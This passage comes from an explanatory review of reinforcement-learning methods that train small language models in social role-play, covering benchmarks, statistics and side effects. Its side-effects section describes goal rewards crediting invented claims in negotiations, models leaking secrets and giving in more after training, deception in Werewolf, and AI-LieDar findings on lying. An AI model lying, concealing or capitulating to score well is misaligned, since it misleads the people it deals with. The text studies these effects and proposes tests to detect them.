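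| Model | Goals achieved on AgentSense | Gain there | Gain on new *SOTOPIA-π* tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArCHer | 55.9% | -2.5 | -0.7 |
| Before training | 58.4% | | |
| SDPO | 61.3% | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Behavior cloning | 61.8% | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| *SOTOPIA-RL* | 64.1% | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| *SocialRL* | 66.7% | 8.3 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.5, for reference | 91.7% | 33.3 | 26.7 |

The methods rank in the same order as on the *SOTOPIA-π* tasks, and most of each gain carries over. This is good evidence that the small models learned more than the style of GPT-4's scenarios. However, Wang and colleagues describe the same judge-based measure for both benchmarks, so if the judge overrates something the models learned in training, it can inflate the scores on both.

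Wang and colleagues tested AMPO on DEMO, a benchmark that is further from the training data. It has 2,000 dialogues, half of them in Chinese, and nearly three-quarters are non-cooperative. They used the models they had trained for SOTOPIA without any further training. With GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as partners, Qwen2.5-7B's goal score rose by 0.16 with one and 0.25 with the other. Llama-3.1-8B's rose by 0.22 and 0.42.

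All four changes are improvements, but small ones. When Qwen2.5-7B talked with itself in SOTOPIA, AMPO raised its score from 7.91 to 8.95, a gain of 1.04. Its DEMO scores started slightly lower, at about 7.6, so they had at least as much room to improve. The SOTOPIA gain therefore did not carry over in full, though the same score may not mean the same thing on both benchmarks.

### Outcomes that a program can compute

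AMPO's developers tested it on two games from NegotiationArena, where measures such as price and profit don't depend on how a conversation sounds to a rating model. In one game, a buyer and a seller agree on a price. In the other, the ultimatum game, the players must agree on how to split a sum of money. Each game had 200 scenarios. The models played each scenario several times and in both roles, with GPT-4o as the partner, for 1,600 evaluations per game.

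These are the average profits before training and after AMPO:

| Game and small model | Its own profit | Both players' profit | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying and selling, Qwen2.5-7B | 11.90 → 17.94 | 13.87 → 23.96 | 86% → 75% |
| Buying and selling, Llama-3.1-8B | 3.12 → 15.57 | 3.82 → 24.00 | 82% → 65% |
| Ultimatum, Qwen2.5-7B | 14.23 → 35.71 | 32.68 → 79.23 | 44% → 45% |
| Ultimatum, Llama-3.1-8B | 14.43 → 34.91 | 22.41 → 76.42 | 64% → 46% |

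The small models earned much more, and a judge's preferences can't explain the increase. Their share of the combined profit, shown in the last column, fell in three cases and hardly changed in the fourth, so they weren't driving harder bargains. They must have reached agreement more often, because the price only divides the gain from a sale between the two sides, and the combined profit rises mainly when more sales go through.

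Part of the improvement may not be in social skill. Llama-3.1-8B won only 9.4% of the buying and selling games before training, and a model can fail to close a deal because it loses track of the rules or the required format. Comparing profits only in games where both versions reached a deal would help show whether the trained model also bargains better.

AMPO's lead over ordinary GRPO is less certain. In Qwen2.5-7B's buying and selling games, the lead was only two percentage points. With 1,600 games each, the margin of error would be about 3.5 points even if the games were independent.

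SOCIALGYM's 22 games offer a wider range of countable results, from bargaining to bluffing, shifting alliances and hidden roles. He and colleagues have every model play every role against other models and convert the results of the 18 competitive games into Elo ratings, as in chess. When a win rate goes from $p_0$ to $p$, the rating changes by

$$400\,\log_{10}\frac{p\,(1-p_0)}{p_0\,(1-p)}$$

For example, raising a werewolf team's win rate from 37% to 67% is worth about 215 points.

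That example comes from an experiment in which GPT-5-mini played against itself, wrote a strategy guide from the results, and read it before each game. The experiment involved no training, but it shows why a test needs several different games. A guide written from the same game raised GPT-5-mini's rating by an average of 51 points over three hidden-role games, mostly because of Werewolf. A guide written from the other games changed it by -13 points, with a 95% interval from -51 to 24. The advice evidently didn't transfer, and a test on Werewolf alone would not have shown this.

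He and colleagues haven't yet tested models before and after social training, but their set-up would suit it. A developer could enter both versions of a small model in the same tournament and compare their ratings in each family of games. A single overall rating would hide too much of the variation between games. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, came last of ten models overall but first in three games. In one of these, Sheriff of Nottingham, players smuggle goods past an inspector and can offer bribes. Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe, while GPT-5-mini inspected 20%. Smugglers offer most of the bribes, so inspecting most bribed bags works well in this game, but a model could do that without any insight into the other players.

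Countable results also depend on how the game is scored. In a bargaining game, GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half, while GPT-4o rejected 78% of such offers. Accepting earns something rather than nothing, but it leaves the opponent ahead, and the tournament rewards finishing ahead. Someone who has to work with the same person next week might reasonably prefer GPT-5-mini's approach.

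The games leave out much of what SOTOPIA is meant to cover. He and colleagues mention resolving a disagreement and building long-term trust, which have no clear winner and can't be reduced to a single score. Neither can comforting Jamie in the café or inviting Mia without annoying her. The games also haven't been compared with human play. A gain in SOCIALGYM is therefore strong evidence only of better play in those games, and a model that shows no gain there may still have improved at the situations they leave out.

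### Blind human ratings

People can judge conversations that no program can score, provided they don't know which model they are reading. Three annotators compared AMPO's conversations in pairs with those of GRPO, cloning and another trained model. They preferred AMPO on goals, relationships and financial benefits, and the developers found no sign of reward hacking. This supports AMPO over the alternatives, but it doesn't show how much people think training improved the small model, because the annotators didn't compare AMPO with the untrained model.

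The usual weakness of human ratings is the size of the sample, and the human test in *SOTOPIA-π* shows what a better one would need. People scored the full method 0.74 points higher than cloning alone on 14 scenarios, and a paired test gave $t = 0.71$. In such a test,

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference, $n$ is the number of scenarios and $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences between scenarios. Solving for $s$ gives

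$$s = \frac{0.74 \times \sqrt{14}}{0.71} \approx 3.9$$

The two models' scores on the same scenario therefore typically differed by several points in either direction, which easily obscures an average difference of 0.74.

The *power* of a test is its chance of finding a significant result when the difference is real. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of scenarios must be about

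$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\delta$ is the true difference. With $s = 3.9$ and $\delta = 0.74$, this comes to about 220 scenarios, or 16 times as many as in the experiment. The difference between the full method and the untrained model was larger (1.40, with $t = 2.07$) and its standard deviation smaller (2.5), so about 26 scenarios would be enough.

Both figures are rough. A standard deviation estimated from 14 scenarios is uncertain, so the number of scenarios needed for the first comparison could range from about 115 to 565. The two standard deviations may also differ only by chance, and using a pooled value of 3.3 for both comparisons would give 155 and 43 scenarios. If the true difference is half the observed one, the required number is four times as large.

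SOTOPIA has only 90 scenarios, so a test with the estimated 220 needs new ones. The 259 held-out tasks in *SocialRL* would be enough. Rating more conversations per scenario also helps, but less than adding scenarios, because one method may suit some scenarios better than others.

The cost is manageable for a company but noticeable for a university group. Wang and colleagues spent $132,400 on recruiting and training people for *Social Arena*, who cast 17,676 votes, or about $7.50 per vote. At the same price, having two people rate a conversation by each of two models on 220 scenarios would cost about $6,600 for 880 ratings. The ratings would take around 180 hours if each needs 10 to 15 minutes, as in SOTOPIA. The comparison with the untrained model is the one to pay for first, because it needs the fewest scenarios and shows whether the training made a difference that people notice.

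### Conversations with people

Even when ratings are blind, the trained model's conversation partner is still another model. In the human tests of *SOTOPIA-π*, *SOTOPIA-RL* and AMPO, people only read the conversations, and *SocialRL* used people to check its judge. None of the four shows whether a person would have accepted the trained model's offer.

Indirect evidence suggests that the partner affects the score. Rating itself on the hard tasks, GPT-4 scored 4.85 with people in the original SOTOPIA experiment and 5.89 with GPT-3.5-turbo in *SOTOPIA-π*. The tasks weren't identical, and the version of GPT-4 may have differed too, so the gap of about one point is only weak evidence that simulated partners are easier.

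A direct test would have people play Victor, the man selling his bicycle, against the small model before and after training. Each person would negotiate with both versions in random order, on different tasks, without being told which is which. Paying participants according to the price they get would give them a reason to hold out, and the price would measure the outcome without a rater. With 26 tasks, two versions and perhaps 15 minutes per conversation, the conversations would take 13 hours in total. But people vary more than copies of one model, so the test should use more than 26 tasks.

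The same data could show whether simulated partners predict people's behavior. A simulated Victor could produce similar average scores to people while being too stubborn early on and too generous at the end, so developers should compare how often simulated and human partners refuse, how quickly they lower their price and what makes them walk away. They should also check whether training improves scores by the same amount with simulated partners as with people. If it raises scores by one point with simulated partners but not at all with people, a simulated test is no use for choosing between methods, even if the conversations look natural.

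*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026), which He and colleagues cite, compares simulated studies with user studies. Making the same comparison with a small model before and after social training would be the most direct test of whether its improvement is real.

### Checklist for reading a training paper

- Look for the gain with each partner separately. At least one partner should be strong and come from a family that supplied no training conversations.
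- Find out which model supplied the reward and which one judged the result. If they are the same or close relatives, treat the size of the gain as an upper estimate.
- Check whether any result, such as a price or a win, is independent of a rating model.
- See whether people rated the untrained model as well as the trained one. Without both scores, there is no human estimate of the gain.
- Count the scenarios as well as the conversations. Fourteen are too few to detect a difference of less than a point.
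- Ask what the error bars cover. Repeated tests of one trained model say nothing about a second training run.
- Look for a rerun by another team, and check whether that team had a competing method.
- Check whether the trained model ever talked with a person.

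## Checking for side effects

A goal score rewards whatever gets a character closer to its goal. If Nora gets the bicycle for $160, she scores the same whether she bargained well or invented a cheaper offer from another seller. Training can also change abilities unrelated to the reward, such as answering questions about history. Developers therefore need to test separately whether the small model gives in too easily, lies, behaves less safely or loses general knowledge.

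### Cooperating or giving in

In people's ratings for *SOTOPIA-π*, training the small model raised its partner's goal score from 2.98 to 5.55, well above the small model's own 4.29. The partner, GPT-3.5-turbo, scored 4.08 when it talked with a copy of itself, which gives a baseline:

| Model tested | Its lead over the partner | Partner's change from 4.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | -0.09 | -1.10 |
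| Self-reinforcement only | -0.81 | +0.05 |
| Behavior cloning only | -1.31 | +0.78 |
| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | -1.26 | +1.47 |
| GPT-4 | +1.61 | -0.44 |

All three trained versions did worse than their partner. GPT-4 did better than its partner, which did slightly worse than it would have with a copy of itself.

Wang, Yu and colleagues interpret the rise in the partner's score as a sign of good cooperation. The small model's own score also rose, but that doesn't rule out the model simply giving in. Suppose that before training, Nora quarrels with Victor until he walks away, and both score 2. After training, she pays $185, and she scores 4 while he scores 9. Both scores have risen even though she gave up almost everything she wanted. Averages over all conversations can't distinguish this from good cooperation, but a comparison limited to conversations that ended in a deal could.

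The goal score encourages giving in, because a near miss scores far higher than a failed deal. Jiang and colleagues, whose OMAR model became much better at seeking compromises, point out that the judge gives higher partial scores when a character finds common ground. Their measure of compromise rates whether a player is flexible and willing to meet in the middle, so it has no obvious way to penalize too much flexibility.

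In one of the paper's examples, Sophia needs to sell apples at $2.00 a pound to stay profitable, and Mia wants to pay $1.50. The trained model, playing Sophia, offers $1.80 for a bulk order and adds delivery. This may be a shrewd way to win a large customer, or it may lose money on every pound. The rater has no figures for Sophia's costs, so it can't determine which.

*SocialRL* had a safeguard against this. Its prompt for rating single turns warns that pleasing the other character can reduce progress toward the goal in a negotiation. For the over-compromise that remained, Wang and colleagues suggest "goal-floor constraints", presumably a minimum result that the model may not go below. The relationship scores with GPT-5.5 as the partner on SOTOPIA-hard help to show the problem:

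| Small model | Goal, before and after | Relationship, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.58 → 5.94 | -0.07 → 0.26 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 7.05 → 6.22 | -0.12 → 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.71 → 6.77 | 1.99 → 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.18 → 5.54 | 2.49 → 2.14 |

After training, Qwen3-8B and Gemma had better relationship scores with GPT-5.5 but worse goal scores, which would be expected if they had learned to give in. Qwen2.5-7B started with the best relationship score and the worst goal score, and training lowered the first and raised the second. The same reward seems to have made two stubborn models give in more and an agreeable one give in less.

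Rewarding good relationships may not cause models to give in. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without the reward for handling the other character's feelings, its success rate with GPT-5.5 on new tasks fell slightly, from 63.3% to 61.8%. Removing the reward should have raised the rate if it had been teaching the model to give in. But Qwen2.5-7B was the model that had become firmer, and nobody has reported the same comparison for Qwen3-8B or Gemma.

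A direct test needs tasks where the right result is no deal. For example, Nora could have a strict limit of $170 while Victor refuses to go below $190. In a matching set of tasks, Victor would accept $165. A cooperative model should walk away in the first set and reach a deal in the second, while a model that gives in will reach a deal in both. A program can read the final price, so the test needs no rating model. Developers should run the test before and after training, and report the partner's goal score as well as the small model's.

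### Lies that help

Yu and colleagues note that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better outcome, so a conversation's success is a poor measure of the quality of each utterance. But their reward has the same problem, because it credits each utterance for its contribution to the goal. If Nora falsely says that a shop nearby sells the same bicycle for $150, and Victor then drops his price to $160, her lie contributed more than anything else she said. The reward model would learn to give claims like this high grades.

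SOTOPIA's scores for secrets and social rules offer little protection against lying. The secrets score penalizes a character for revealing a secret, but not for lying to hide one. The social rules score covers moral rules and could penalize lying, but only if the rating model detects the lie, and nothing in Nora's profile contradicts her story about the shop. Neither score was part of the reward in *SOTOPIA-π* or in the main version of *SOTOPIA-RL*. OMAR's reward included both, but under a plain average, a lie that raises the goal score by three points and lowers the social rules score by two still increases the reward.

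Yu and colleagues' results also show secrets leaking more often after training. These are GPT-4o's ratings on all tasks, with the cloned model as the partner:

| Training | Secrets | Goal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | -0.09 | 7.80 | 3.55 |
| Cloning, then goal reward only | -0.06 | 8.11 | 3.80 |
| Cloning, then relationship reward only | -0.03 | 8.33 | 3.91 |
| Cloning, then knowledge reward only | -0.03 | 7.76 | 3.82 |
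| Cloning, then all three rewards | -0.61 | 8.57 | 3.94 |
| The same, with goal counted double | -1.31 | 8.12 | 3.60 |

If a typical leak lowers the score by five points, a score of -0.61 corresponds to a leak in about one conversation in eight, compared with one in 55 after cloning. The model with three equally weighted rewards still has the highest overall score, because the extra leaks lower the average over seven dimensions by only 0.07.

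None of the three rewards had this effect alone. Perhaps a model rewarded for both closeness and finding out about the other character learns that sharing a secret invites one in return. Having more turns in which to leak a secret doesn't seem to explain the effect by itself, because the model trained on the goal reward alone talked for about as many turns without leaking more. The reward doesn't account for leaking secrets, just as it doesn't account for lying.

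Training on success at some tasks would reward a model for deceiving better. In one kind of SOTOPIA task, both characters must reveal a secret without letting the other know whose it is. Wang, Yu and colleagues compared models on ten versions of this task. GPT-4 concealed whose secret it was with phrases such as "a friend of mine", while the cloned model usually avoided the subject and, when it did tell the secret, revealed that it was its own.

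Werewolf also rewards deception. Jiang and colleagues found that werewolves who survived to the end had manipulated the vote in 43% of cases, compared with 26% for those voted out. This suggests that deception helped werewolves survive, but the figures don't show how much more the model deceived after training, because they don't compare it with the model before training. Lying is also part of the game, and it is an open question whether a model trained on Werewolf lies more in ordinary conversations.

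*AI-LieDar* (2024) tested models with no special training for social goals in 60 scenarios where honesty conflicted with the goal, simulating 2,160 conversations with a user. Removing the motive to lie raised the rate of truthful behavior by about 40%. Outright falsification changed less, so the improvement presumably came largely from replacing evasions and half-truths. Models sometimes lied even when steered toward honesty, although stronger models were easier to steer. Changes in truthfulness affected success most in scenarios with measurable goals, such as selling something. Success is also easiest to verify in these scenarios, but a program that checks the price can accurately reward a sale made dishonestly.

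Developers can check a small model for lying by writing the relevant facts into its profile. For example, Victor's profile could say that the bicycle's rear brake is faulty, and Nora could ask about the brakes. A separate judge with a list of the facts then labels the answer as true, evasive or false, which is easier than spotting a lie without knowing the truth. Half of the tasks should give Victor no reason to lie, so that developers can tell ordinary mistakes from deception.

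The same judge can check the training data before training starts. If false statements are more common in the conversations the filter keeps than in those it drops, training is likely to make the model lie more often. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that current tests may not fully capture manipulative or deceptive behavior.

### One test of violence

The safety evidence in *SOTOPIA-π* comes from a single task, in which one character wants to injure a third person and the other wants to express dislike of that person but prevent violence. Wang, Yu and colleagues labeled nine conversations by hand for each model in each role. They counted a conversation as engaged if it lasted more than four turns and the model did something in more than half of its turns.

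These are the results for models playing the would-be attacker:

| Model | Expressed intent to injure | Toxic words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 44% | 0.3 |
| Mistral-7B before training | 100% | 3.6 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 100% | 5.5 |
| Behavior cloning only | 100% | 7.5 |
| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 44% | 0.9 |

The fully trained model matched GPT-4 on intent to injure and used far fewer toxic words than the untrained one. As the peacemaker, it proposed an average of 2.9 alternatives to violence, compared with 0.2 for the untrained model and 1.2 for GPT-4. Each stage of training on its own failed to reduce the intent to injure and made the language more toxic.

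The toxic word counts are hard to compare because the trained models engaged more. The untrained Mistral-7B engaged in only two of its nine conversations (22%), so it had fewer chances to use toxic words. Counting toxic words per thousand words would be fairer, and the untrained model might turn out to be the most toxic.

Nine conversations is also a small sample, so the 44% rate (four in nine) has a 95% interval from about 14% to 79%. The description of the test doesn't make clear whether the untrained model expressed intent to injure in all nine of its conversations or whether its 100% covers only the two in which it engaged. The difference from four in nine is statistically significant in the first case ($p \approx 0.03$) but could easily be due to chance in the second ($p \approx 0.45$).

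Even a solid result would apply only to this scenario, not to one where a character wants to cheat a customer or pressure a friend into lending money. It also wouldn't explain why the model improved. Training on goals should, if anything, make a model pursue a violent goal harder. The improvement is also hard to attribute to copying GPT-4's restraint, because the model that had only copied GPT-4 showed no such restraint.

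Neither published abstract makes clear how narrow the evidence is. The arXiv abstract says that the method works "while improving the safety of language agents". The ACL conference abstract goes further and says the result uncovers weaknesses in standard "safety training paradigms", because safety improved without any training for it. One task can't support a conclusion about safety training in general. The body of the arXiv version does list the use of a single task as a limitation, and its ethical statement says that toxic language and harmful suggestions can emerge during training.

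A more useful test would cover many kinds of harmful goals. With 50 tasks and one conversation on each, a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Developers should keep these tasks out of the training set, because a goal-based filter would tend to discard conversations in which a character fails its goal by deciding not to hurt anyone. They should also check automatically written tasks for harmful goals.

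### Toxicity, morality and variety

Yu and colleagues used two existing benchmarks to see whether reinforcement learning had made their model less safe. RealToxicityPrompts gives a model the beginning of a text and measures how toxic its continuations are. ETHICS includes everyday moral questions. The researchers ran both with ordinary instructions and with instructions designed to provoke bad behavior:

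| Measure | Instructions | Cloned model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity of the worst continuation | Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Average toxicity of the worst continuation | Hostile | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Chance of a toxic continuation | Ordinary | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Chance of a toxic continuation | Hostile | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy on moral questions | Ordinary | 0.86 | 0.86 |
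| Accuracy on moral questions | Hostile | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The average toxicity of the worst continuations barely changed, despite the large drop from 0.78 to 0.50. The usual cutoff for calling a continuation toxic is 0.5, and many may have moved from just above it to just below. The other results are almost identical, so these tests show no sign that reinforcement learning made the model less safe.

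However, the comparison starts from the cloned model, so it would not show any harm done by cloning. Adding the untrained Qwen2.5-7B to the table would fix this with little extra work. The benchmarks also consist of isolated texts and questions, where the model has no private goal. A model can answer moral questions correctly and still mislead a buyer to make a sale.

Yu and colleagues also worried that training might reduce the model to short, formulaic replies. Their test of "diversity" counts words and turns:

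| Model | Words per utterance | Turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 37.2 | 14.4 |
| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 35.5 | 10.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, goal only | 51.8 | 19.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, three rewards | 76.5 | 19.6 |

The replies clearly didn't get shorter, but their length doesn't measure their variety. A model that gave the same 77-word speech in every conversation would pass this test. Conversations averaged 19.6 turns out of a maximum of 20, so nearly all of them ran to the limit or close to it, which may be a new problem. The trained model may be building rapport, or it may be failing to end the conversation after a deal.

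Variety is easy to measure directly. Developers can sample several replies to the same context and count how many use a different argument or offer, and check how often the same phrases appear across unrelated tasks. They can also count the turns that follow an agreement.

### General knowledge

Fine-tuning on one kind of text can make a model worse at others, an effect called *catastrophic forgetting*. Wang, Yu and colleagues tested for it with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects:

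| Model | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 49.21 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 43.46 |
| Behavior cloning only | 47.48 |
| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 48.57 |

The full method lowered the score by only 0.64 points, which supports the claim that it preserves general knowledge. Self-reinforcement alone lowered it by 5.75 points, a drop too large to plausibly be due to chance on a test of about 14,000 questions.

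The model may not have forgotten any facts, though. The researchers had it write out its answers, and replaced any answer that contained no recognizable choice with a random one. Each question has four options, so random answers are right 25% of the time. If the untrained model's answers were all readable, the share of unreadable answers needed to explain the whole drop is

$$\frac{49.21-43.46}{49.21-25}\approx 24\%$$

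Social training teaches the model to reply with an action in a fixed format, which could plausibly lead it to format some multiple-choice answers incorrectly. The score partly recovers with the full method, which also fits a formatting problem, since training on social conversations is unlikely to restore forgotten facts about subjects such as chemistry.

Developers can check whether a drop in a multiple-choice score reflects a real loss of knowledge by counting the unreadable answers, or by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the four options, which requires no written answer. If the loss is real, a developer who trained with QLoRA can switch the adapter off for factual questions and on for conversations. That doesn't help when a conversation depends on facts, as when a sales assistant explains a warranty, so the test should include factual questions asked in the middle of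 a role-play.
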